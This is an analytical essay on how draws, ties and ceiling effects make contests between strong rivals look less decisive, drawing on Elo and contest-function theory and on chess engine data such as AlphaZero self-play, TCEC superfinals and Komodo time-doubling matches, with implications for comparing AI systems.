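# Draws, Ties and Ceiling Effects in Competition Between Leading AI Systems

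## What makes a contest decisive, and what does a draw do to the odds?

In economics, a contest is a situation where rivals spend effort or money to raise their chance of winning a prize. Two chess programs in a match are rivals in this sense, and so are two companies that build language models (AI systems that read and write text) for the same customers. When both rivals are very strong, many of their contests end in ties. The best chess engines mostly draw with each other, people who compare the answers of two chatbots often call them equally good, and two leading models may pass nearly all the same tasks on a test. A tie sometimes means that the rivals are equally able, but it can also come from the rules of the game, the marking of the test or the limits of the judge, in which case one rival may actually be better.

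A contest can be decisive in two senses. *Decisiveness* is how strongly a lead in ability or spending raises the chance of winning. The *decisive share* is the share of games or comparisons that end with a winner. If two players settle every game by tossing a coin, the decisive share is 100 percent but decisiveness is zero, because skill doesn't help. If nine games in ten are drawn and the better player wins all the rest, the decisive share is only 10 percent, even though skill fully determines who wins those remaining games.

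### The Elo formula and the half point

The usual yardstick for strength in games is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Each player carries a number, and only the gap between two numbers matters:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A 100-point rating lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, or 0.91 against 0.09.

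Chess gives one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, so a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The same expected score can therefore reflect different chances of winning. A score of 0.75 can mean 75 wins and 25 losses in a hundred games, or 50 wins and 50 draws. Elo's formula gives the same rating gap for both records, although most people would think the second player much harder to beat. Elo treated a draw as a sign that the two players had performed at nearly the same level, but he never specified how near. This does little harm in a club tournament, but when two engines draw most of their games, the odds of either one winning depend largely on how near their performances must be to produce a draw.

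The formula rests on an older statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number for strength. Neumann and Gros (2022) explain the connection in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. A player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and its Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as it has strength, and one ticket picked at random decides the winner. A player with a lead of 400 Elo points has ten times as many tickets as its opponent.

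### Contest success functions

Economists use the same lottery with money in place of strength. A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort or spending into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey the many versions, which economists have applied to advertising, patent races, lawsuits, wars and sport. In all of them a side's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. The most common version goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If one side spends x and the other y, then

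chance that the first side wins = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures decisiveness. If the first side spends twice as much as the second, it wins 59 percent of the time with r = 0.5, 67 percent with r = 1, and 89 percent with r = 3. As r falls towards zero, the contest turns into a lottery in which spending has no effect. As r grows without limit, it turns into what economists call an all-pay auction, where the higher spender is certain to win, even with a lead of a single dollar.

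Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote the formula in a form that is easier to remember, in which the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their spending raised to the exponent. He called the exponent the "mass effect parameter". He also noted that each side's chance of winning can instead be read as its share of the prize, which suits a market in which customers divide between two products. When the exponent is 1 or less, each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. When it is above 1, returns increase at first. With an exponent of 3, an extra dollar does most for a side that spends about 79 percent of what its rival spends, so in a decisive contest a follower gains most from extra spending shortly before it matches its rival.

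Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that this formula follows from a few simple requirements. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) lists them: more effort must help, the contest between two parties must not depend on third parties, and multiplying everybody's effort by the same number must not change the chances. So if two AI companies both increase their spending tenfold, the formula with a fixed r predicts no change in the odds between them. If contests between them become more even as both grow, then their spending has become more equal, r has fallen, or the measurement has changed.

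Hirshleifer preferred a rival family of formulas, in which only the difference between the two efforts counts. Under these formulas, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, which he thought realistic where information is poor or the victor tires. Several recent models of competition between AI developers belong to the broader family of logistic or "logit" contests. The leading example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a logit contest to divide the prize. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the chance of victory depends on the front-runner's lead in capability divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. As that uncertainty shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

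Jia and colleagues point out that the difference form becomes the ratio form when you take logarithms of effort. If ability grows with the logarithm of spending, a contest that depends on the difference in ability also depends on the ratio of spending. The Elo system works this way.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a contest's decisiveness can matter. In its model, three companies race through a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier raises a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. At that level of decisiveness, the companies devote 50 percent of their computing power to making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe is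 75 percent. If the contest is half as decisive, the share of computing power drops to 8 percent, the period lasts 29 months, and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, the share rises to the highest the model allows and the probability rises to 81 percent.

These figures come from scenario assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. Gan chose the decisiveness parameter, rather than measuring it, so that racing companies would settle on the 50 percent research share that the scenario assumes. The exercise supports the conditional claim that behaviour in a race could depend heavily on how decisive it is, but gives no evidence of how decisive the real contest is.

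### From Elo points to the exponent

For programs that play games, r is measurable. *Compute* is the amount of computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Let one program have compute x and its rival y, and suppose that each doubling of compute adds s Elo points. The conversion takes three lines:

1. By the Elo formula, the first side's expected score divided by the second's is 10^(gap/400).
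2. If each doubling adds s points, the gap is s × log₂(x/y).
3. The ratio of scores is therefore (x/y)^(s/120.4), which is Tullock's formula with r = s/120.4.

An Elo lead of 120.4 points, or 400 × log₁₀(2), is equivalent to holding twice as many lottery tickets as the opponent. The resulting formula is Tullock's, with the chance of winning replaced by the expected score, which is equal to it in a game without draws.

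Neumann and Gros measured the exponent on training compute in two games. They trained well over a thousand programs on Connect Four and several hundred on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. All of the programs used AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns from games against itself. The exponent was 0.55 for both games, which amounts to about 66 Elo points per doubling of compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Andy Jones had earlier trained similar programs on Hex, another board game, and found that the gain per doubling stayed the same on boards of different sizes. His rule of thumb was that a program with twice the compute wins about two games in three, which implies an exponent of 1, but Neumann and Gros calculate from his data that it was nearer 1.3. They do not know why Hex should be so much more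 decisive than their own two games, though the cause may be the design of the neural networks or the games themselves. Either way, r depends on the game and on how compute is turned into skill, so there is no reason to assume that a value from one setting holds in another.

The table converts some values of s into expected scores for a side with more compute. The last row is hypothetical.

| Elo points per doubling (s) | Exponent r | Score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times |
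|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 (Hex, as Neumann and Gros calculate) | 1.3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 120 (Jones's rule of thumb) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 66 (Connect Four and Pentago) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 20 (hypothetical) | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

If each doubling of compute adds 20 rating points, a side with a hundred times its rival's compute can expect to score only 68 points in a hundred games. So when r is low, even an enormous advantage in resources can look modest. How many rating points the best chess engines still gain from each doubling has to be measured.

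### How draws flatten the score

Let d be the chance of a draw, and let w be the win-loss ratio, meaning the stronger side's wins divided by its losses with draws left out. Of the games that somebody wins, the stronger side takes the fraction w/(1+w). Add half a point for each draw, and

expected score = d/2 + (1 − d) × w/(1 + w)

In this example, a player wins four games for every one it loses, so w = 4, and only the frequency of draws changes.

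| Chance of a draw | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | Expected score | Elo gap | r, if the whole lead came from one doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 0, 20 | 0.80 | 241 | 2.0 |
| Half | 40, 50, 10 | 0.65 | about 108 | 0.89 |
| Nine in ten | 8, 90, 2 | 0.53 | about 21 | 0.17 |

The stronger side wins four out of five decisive games in every row, but its Elo lead shrinks by more than 90% from the top row to the bottom. Someone who saw only the Elo gaps might well conclude that the weaker side had almost caught up, or that adding compute had stopped improving skill, but these records don't support either conclusion.

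Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows that a player's margin above one half equals (1 − d) times their margin in decisive games. If nine games in ten are drawn, the draws remove nine tenths of that margin. The highest score a player can get is 1 − d/2, by winning every game that is not drawn. With nine draws in ten games, that maximum is 0.55, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 35 points, however much stronger the player is.

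The formula holds for any match, but it does not predict how often two players will draw. The table keeps w at 4 while d rises, but in actual play both may change together, because a player who improves may turn draws into wins or start to draw games it used to lose. The example therefore shows that the Elo gap can shrink even when one player's superiority in decisive games is unchanged. Finding out whether this happens with chess engines or language models requires counting wins and losses separately from draws, and published ratings often omit those counts. The same arithmetic applies to language models whenever a ranking counts a tie, a comparison in which neither model is judged better, as half a win for each.

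### Four ways to end level

If a game has a best possible way of playing, skill has an upper limit. Two players who have both reached it can no longer outplay each other, and their games may end in draws. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four programs gained Elo points steadily with every increase in size, until the gains stopped within about ten points of a solver that plays perfectly. The first player wins Connect Four with perfect play, so two perfect players would each win one game of a game pair (two games from the same opening with colours reversed) rather than draw both, and the match would still end level. Two such programs are equally good at Connect Four, but one might still be far more capable at other tasks.

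On a test with a maximum score, a model that answers 99 percent of questions correctly scores less than one point below one that answers 99.9 percent, even though it makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues generalize this by comparing a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a poorer one, whose spending stays fixed and who gains only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms that everyone shares. On any measure that rises with compute and has an upper limit, the difference between them eventually vanishes, however fast the ratio of their compute grows. Without an upper limit, the difference can last forever. It disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

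The same capability can be measured with or without a ceiling. In a game without draws, a player's share of wins against a fixed opponent cannot pass 100 percent, but its Bradley-Terry strength can rise indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One gives an AI system jobs of a fixed length and wants them done correctly, so she will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the system can manage, so he will keep seeing a difference. Neither measure is wrong, because the engineers need different things from the system. The theorem concerns the long run, however, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap may widen for a considerable time before it closes.

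Extra compute may add less skill, which means a lower r in the contest formula. The systems' abilities then move closer together even though their resources do not. This is most visible when a system gets more time to think about a single problem. Fogelson and colleagues report that, in Jones's experiments, Elo ratings levelled off as programs used more compute per move. They describe the same kind of sharply diminishing returns for language models on METR's time-horizon measure, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. That measure has no upper limit, so a ceiling on the scale cannot explain the result.

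Finally, the judge may not detect the difference between the two sides. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which each side's performance is partly luck, and the contest is a draw whenever the estimated difference between the performances is below a threshold. A wider threshold produces more draws from the same performances, and it also changes the odds in the contests that still have a winner. Suppose the better side would win four times in five if every contest had a winner. In one version of the model, a threshold wide enough to make 35 percent of contests draws raises that side's win-loss ratio from 4 to about 7, because a larger share of the weaker side's wins are narrow enough to become draws. A judge who misses small differences can therefore make the better side look weaker by its score but stronger by its win-loss ratio. Economists have built other contest models with draws, including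 the one in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023), mainly to study how much the rivals will spend.

These causes call for different conclusions about AI. If extra compute adds less skill, a company with far more of it has a smaller advantage in ability than its budget suggests. If the systems have reached the test's maximum score, or the judge cannot tell their answers apart, the company's advantage may be as large as ever, and a harder test or a more discerning judge would reveal it. Best play doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the rivals are equal at the task but further ability would not improve their results.

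The following sections examine whether competition between leading AI systems becomes less decisive over time, even when one side has far more computing power. More draws, more ties and smaller score gaps would be consistent with this, but they could also appear if the leader's superiority had not changed. A convincing case requires evidence that a given lead in compute produces a smaller lead in ability than it once did, on a measure where the leader can still score higher.

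## Why do the strongest chess engines draw so often?

The usual answer is that chess is a draw when neither side makes a mistake. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, addressed the question in 1889, and most strong players since then have agreed that White's first-move advantage is too small to force a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, also treats a draw as the likely result of best play. Nobody has proved that it is. A game begins with 32 pieces, and computers have worked out the exact result of every position only for seven pieces or fewer.

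With perfect play from both sides, every chess position has one fixed result: a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. From a drawn position, a player can keep the draw or make a losing mistake, but can win only if the opponent makes one. So if the starting position is a draw, every win requires at least one losing mistake, and players who make fewer of them will draw more often.

Suppose that in 100 games the weaker of two chess engines makes a losing mistake in 20 and the stronger one in 10, never both in the same game. The stronger engine wins 20 games, loses 10 and draws 70, which gives it an Elo lead of 35 points. Now suppose that both engines improve until they make a tenth as many of these mistakes. The stronger one wins 2 games, loses 1 and draws 97, and its lead falls to about 3.5 points. It still makes half as many losing mistakes as its rival, but such mistakes now decide only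 3 games in 100.

Draws are common even when one engine is plainly better. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first published match against the engine Stockfish, played at one minute a move. It had the white pieces in 25 of its wins. Under the Elo formula, its overall score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 points.

Researchers have shown that two other popular games are draws with best play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced this result for checkers, after computations they had begun in 1989. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello on its standard board.

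Some games cannot end in a draw. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones, and on a full board exactly one player has a winning chain. The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Go gives White points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, and including a half point in the komi rules out most draws. If perfect play gave Black a margin of 7 points on the board, Black would win every game between perfect players with a komi of 6.5 and lose every game with a komi of 7.5.

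Abolishing the draw doesn't make a game more sensitive to skill. Hex has no draws, but perfect players would still split every pair of games, as they would in Connect Four.

### What happened when AlphaZero played itself

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a program given more time to think should draw more games against itself, and White's score should move towards 50 percent. If White can force a win, White's score should eventually climb towards 100 percent. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports the relevant figures, although the study's main purpose was to find more interesting versions of chess. The researchers trained AlphaZero separately on classical chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules. Each trained program then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move.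 To avoid repeated games, the researchers chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring those that the program's search had examined most.

| Rule set | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
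| Pawns move only one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawns may move two squares from the second or third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawns may move back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
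| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Draws rose and White's score fell in all ten rule sets. This fits the view that classical chess is a draw and suggests that the variants may be too, but it doesn't prove either. A forced win too deep for AlphaZero to find in a minute would produce the same figures. AlphaZero also had the same blind spots on both sides, so some losing mistakes may have gone unpunished.

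With more time per move, White won a larger share of the decisive games, but its overall score moved towards 50 percent because so few games were decisive. Across all ten rule sets, White won 2.3 games for every loss at one second a move and 5 for every loss at one minute. The second ratio is rough because only 300 games at one minute a move had a winner, but the increase is clear enough.

Human players draw much less often than engines under the same rules. Tomašev and colleagues report that 89 percent of games had a winner at a tournament of chess without castling in Chennai in January 2020. In AlphaZero's games without castling at one minute a move, 3 percent did. Rule changes also seem to have less effect as play improves. The follow-up article *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that counting stalemate as a win, a long-debated reform, removed 2.4 percent of the draws at one second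 a move and 0.8 percent at one minute.

### The engine championship, season by season

Engines from different developers compete in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which has run since 2010 and serves as an unofficial world championship for computers. Each season ends with a long match between the two best engines. In the first final, in 2011, 23 of the 40 games (58 percent) were draws. By Season 8, the first with a 100-game final, the share of draws had risen to 89 percent. The table lists every final since then, with wins and losses counted from the winner's side. Leela is short for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method.

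| Season | Ended | Winner | Runner-up | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2015 | Komodo | Stockfish | 9 | 89 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 2016 | Stockfish | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 2017 | Houdini | Komodo | 15 | 76 | 9 | 6 |
| 11 | 2018 | Stockfish | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 18 |
| 12 | 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 29 | 62 | 9 | 20 |
| 13 | 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 16 | 78 | 6 | 10 |
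| 14 | 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 14 | 79 | 7 | 7 |
| 16 | 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 9 |
| 17 | 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 17 | 71 | 12 | 5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 7 |
| 19 | 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 6 |
| 21 | 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 | 12 |
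| 22 | 2022 | Stockfish | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 19 |
| 23 | 2022 | Stockfish | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 | 17 |
| 24 | 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 4 |
| 26 | 2024 | Stockfish | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 14 |
| 27 | 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 17 |
| 28 | 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 15 |
| 29 | 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 18 |

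Draws fell from 73 in Season 19 to 36 in Season 29. At first sight this contradicts everything above, because better engines on faster machines should have drawn more. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, a report from the site that organises the championship, describes each season's Stockfish as "palpably stronger" than the last, and the computers used in Season 28 as far beyond any other public setup.

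The openings are the most likely explanation. The organisers prescribe the first moves of each game, so the engines start from a position neither chose, and they play it twice with colours reversed. My TCEC Experience (2023), a blog that follows the championship, and its later *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) record that Jeroen Noomen, a specialist in engine openings, selected the positions for the finals of Seasons 25 to 27. By Season 29, the stated aim of the uneven starts was to stop all the games from ending in draws. Uneven starts were already in use by Season 18, and grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* (2020) describes one of that season's prescribed lines as a "disaster" for Black.

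### How a lopsided opening produces winners

Stockfish's developers write that top engines of similar strength now draw nearly 100 percent of their games from balanced openings, especially with longer thinking times and powerful hardware. In their example, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. They call this a convincing win, but it amounts to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Starting positions that clearly favor one side reduce the draws and, they note, increase the measured Elo differences.

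Stockfish's evaluations indicate how large the starting advantage should be. Its developers used fast games that Stockfish played against itself to scale the evaluations so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. From a balanced start, an engine has to make a serious mistake to lose. At an advantage of 1.0, the game is close to both a draw and a win, so even a small inaccuracy may change the result.

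AlphaZero drew less often when it started from openings that experts consider slightly inferior. Tomašev and colleagues had it play 1,000 games from each of four such openings, at one second a move. In classical chess, it drew between 70 and 78 percent of these games, compared with 88 percent of its ordinary games. The King's Gambit, in which White offers a pawn on the second move, produced the fewest draws, with 234 wins for Black and 63 for White.

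A position can also be too lopsided. Suppose two equal engines play a pair of independent games, each playing White once, from an opening that White either wins or draws. If White's chance of winning is p, one engine comes out ahead in the pair with probability 2p(1 − p).

| White's chance of winning | Games drawn | Pairs with two draws | Pairs with one win each | Pairs that one engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
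| 5% | 95% | 90% | Under 1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | Under 1% | 90% | 9.5% |

In the bottom row, almost no games are drawn, but the match separates the engines no better than in the top row because White wins nearly every game and each engine plays White half the time. Luck decides which of two equal engines wins a pair. A slightly better engine will win more than half of the decided pairs, and openings near the middle row give it the most chances to win a pair.

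More thinking time can move an opening out of that middle range, toward either a draw or a win. AlphaZero still drew most of its King's Gambit games when it had longer to think, despite Black's advantage. In the variant with sideways pawn moves, one unusual reply to the Queen's Gambit gave White 72 percent wins at one second a move, and White won every game in a small sample at one minute a move. If every chess position really is either won or drawn, fewer openings will have uncertain results as engines get stronger, and Noomen's successors will have more trouble finding useful ones.

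### Traded wins are ties too

When White wins both games of a pair, each engine scores one point out of two, the same as if they had drawn twice. Two White wins add nothing to the draw count, though, so a final can have few draws even if most of its pairs are level.

Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 50 games of the Season 29 final. Thirty-one had a winner, but 22 of those were in pairs in which each engine won once, so only nine affected the difference in score. White won 29 of the 31. Black's only two wins came in the two games that began with an old gambit in the Vienna Game.

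Results of this kind exist for four finals, or parts of them:

| Final | Games with a winner | Pairs with two draws | Pairs with traded wins | Pairs won by Stockfish | Pairs won by its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 22 | 37 of 100 | 22 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| Season 26 | 48 of 100 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 5 |
| Season 28, first half | 31 of 50 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Season 29, first half | 31 of 50 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

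The Season 22 row combines the final score with the statement in Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* that Stockfish lost no opening, and assumes that Stockfish won no opening with both colours. The rows for Seasons 26 and 28 follow from the running scores in My TCEC Experience (2024) and My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025).

The share of games with a winner rose from 37 percent to 62 percent between the first and last rows. The share of pairs with a winner was 38 percent in Season 22, 48 percent in both Season 26 and the first half of Season 28, and 36 percent in the first half of Season 29. Two of these figures come from only 25 pairs each, and Stockfish had three different opponents, so small changes mean little. Still, there is no sign that pairs became more decisive as games did. The lopsided openings largely replaced pairs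 of two draws with pairs in which each engine won one game.

Lopsided openings also affect the win-loss ratio. Leaving out draws is a good way to recover the difference in strength that they hide if the openings are balanced, but wins traded from lopsided openings add equally to both sides' totals and pull the ratio towards one. Over the games in the table, Stockfish won 98 and lost 49, a ratio of 2. Counted by pairs of games, it won 56 and lost 8, a ratio of 7. The second ratio leaves out the wins that the opening gave to each side in turn, though neither is the true ratio of the engines' strengths.

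Engines often trade wins because they choose the same moves as best. In one pair of games from Season 26, Stockfish and Leela played the same sequence for 25 plies (a ply is one move by one side), and White won both games. In a pair from Season 25, they repeated 53 plies and drew both games. A pair of games can't show any difference between two engines while they choose identical moves with either colour.

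To win a pair, an engine usually has to draw from the worse side and win from the better one. All nine pair wins in the first half of Season 29 happened this way. Sadler describes a similar result in the French Defence pair of Season 18, where Stockfish held the bad position as Black "without ever looking seriously troubled", then won the reverse game as White to take a lead it never gave up.

Stockfish has won all twelve finals since that one, by 4 to 19 points over a hundred games. A lead of 4, as in Seasons 24 and 25, could easily be luck, since chance alone typically moves the difference over 50 pairs by four or five. The leads of 14 to 18 in each of the last four finals are much harder to explain that way, and even a modest edge adds up over a long match. Some points, though, came from the clock rather than better chess. In the first half of the Season 28 final, Leela twice ran out of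 time in level or nearly level positions, and one of those losses turned a pair of likely draws into a win for Stockfish.

The falling number of draws is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the engines are. Stockfish's lead was 9 points in Season 19 and 18 in Season 29, but its opponent in Season 29 was a different engine and the openings did more to expose mistakes. In 2025 the organisers thought the top division was getting closer, with six or more engines in contention for a place in the final, up from three. Stockfish could have improved, or its challengers could have caught up a little while the new openings made the remaining gap easier to see. The season results aren't enough to tell which happened, because the openings and opponents weren't kept the same.

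### Days per move, and a missing knight

Correspondence chess is played without this help from the openings, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, so one or two wins can be enough for the title. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult engines. In AlphaZero's games, draws became more common as thinking time rose from one second to one minute per move, and correspondence chess continues that trend with much more analysis behind each move. The comparison is loose, because the players can all use the same engines and would be close in strength for that reason alone.

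Against human opponents, engines win too often rather than draw too often. Stockfish's developers say it has become almost impossible to place the engine on the human rating scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. Two engines of quite different strength may both beat a grandmaster in practically every game from the normal starting position, in which case the grandmaster's results can't show which engine is better.

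When an engine wins every game against human opponents, the results can't distinguish one level of engine play from another. Piece odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces or pawns, make those differences measurable. In 2007 the engine Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each without a pawn, and won 5½ to 2½. Since 2024, versions of Leela trained to play without a knight, normally worth about three pawns, have beaten grandmasters in fast games. Fast games are easier for the engine, so the two handicaps are not directly comparable.

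These matches also show a skill that perfect-play results don't measure. A side that starts a knight down is almost certainly lost against a flawless opponent, but Leela's odds versions win by choosing positions in which a human is likely to go wrong, even when another move would be as good or better against perfect defence. An engine can do the same in a drawn position, where many moves keep the draw but some are harder for the opponent to answer. Two engines that never lose to each other could therefore still differ in how often they beat a weaker player.

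A knight would be far too large a handicap between two top engines. The side with the extra knight would win, so each engine would win one game when they replayed with colours reversed. The useful handicap shrinks as the engines get closer in strength, and for equal engines it is about 1.0 on Stockfish's evaluation scale.

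## How much does extra thinking time still buy near perfect play?

Engine testers can also run matches at time odds, in which one side gets more thinking time than the other. If both sides are copies of the same engine, they differ only in how many positions they can examine, so doubling the time nearly doubles the compute used in play. The score then directly measures the gain per doubling.

### Eight doublings of Komodo

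The reference experiment is *Doubling of time control*, which Andreas Strangmüller posted as fastgm on the computer-chess forum TalkChess in October 2016. It reports eight matches of the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself, with one copy given twice as much time as the other. The time limits rose from 20 seconds a game against 10 in the first match to 2,560 seconds against 1,280 in the last, with a small increment for every move. Each match had 3,000 games, from 1,500 opening positions played with both colours. Komodo ran on one processor core, without endgame tables, and played every game to its end. In the last match, the two copies used a total of about 5,700 hours of thinking time.

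Chessprogramming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results from the side of the copy with more time. The last two columns follow from them.

| Seconds per game | Elo gain | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win-loss ratio | Exponent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 7.7 | 1.20 |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% | 8.7 | 1.10 |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% | 6.8 | 0.93 |
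| 160 against 80 | 101 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% | 7.6 | 0.84 |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% | 7.3 | 0.77 |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% | 5.8 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% | 4.3 | 0.49 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 4.3 | 0.42 |

The gain from doubling Komodo's thinking time fell by 65 percent, from 144 points to 51. According to fastgm, each doubling still added between 1.6 and 2 plies to Komodo's average search depth, which rose from 15.4 plies to 29.9, but the added depth decided fewer games. The copy with more time lost roughly one game in twenty throughout, while its wins fell from 45 percent of games to 19 percent and draws replaced those wins.

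To separate the effect of the draws, keep one quantity fixed and change the other. In the first match the copy with more time won 88.5 percent of the decisive games, and in the last it won 81.2 percent. Its margin above an even score is the decisive share times the excess of that figure over 50 percent. For the first match that is 0.508 × 0.385 = 0.196, a score of 0.696, which the Elo formula converts to 144 points. For the last it is 0.234 × 0.312 = 0.073, a score of 0.573, or 51 points. Mixing the two matches gives the other two cells:

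| | 49.2% draws | 76.6% draws |
|---|---|---|
| Win-loss ratio 7.7 | 144 Elo | 63 Elo |
| Win-loss ratio 4.3 | 114 Elo | 51 Elo |

The total loss is 93 Elo points. If the draws change first, they remove 81 points and the lower win-loss ratio removes the other 12. If the ratio changes first, it removes 30 points and the draws remove 63. So draws account for 68 to 87 percent of the loss. The order matters because the two quantities multiply, and whichever changes first acts on a larger lead.

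The gain also shrank unevenly over time. Through the first five matches, the win-loss ratio moved between 6.8 and 8.7 with no clear trend, while the gain dropped to 93 points. With the ratio held at 7.7 and draws at 65.3 percent, the formula gives a gain of 95 points, so draws explain nearly all of the drop over those matches. The ratio fell only in the last three matches, and chance is unlikely to explain that fall. Even the last match had 132 losses, and if the games are treated as independent, its ratio lies between about 3.6 and 5.2, compared with 6.6 to 9.0 in the first match.

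The win-loss ratio probably understates how much the benefit of extra time shrank. In the threshold model that Jia and colleagues describe, a wider band of draws raises the ratio even if the players' abilities stay the same, yet Komodo's ratio fell as its draws increased. Solving the model for the Komodo results gives an underlying lead of about 224 points per doubling of thinking time at the start and 141 at the end, a fall of 37 percent. The model may be wrong for chess, but on both measures the benefit of extra time shrank, and by much less than the drop in the Elo column.

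### Is the decline an artefact?

Dann Corbit, the first to reply to Strangmüller's post, thought the results exposed a "fundamental flaw in the Elo model". He argued that an engine obviously plays better moves with an hour to think than with a second, and that the draws probably just reflected more careful play by both sides. Sven Schüle answered that the figures didn't show the engine getting weaker at long time controls, only that the differences were shrinking. The eight gains added up to 766 points for Komodo with 256 times the thinking time.

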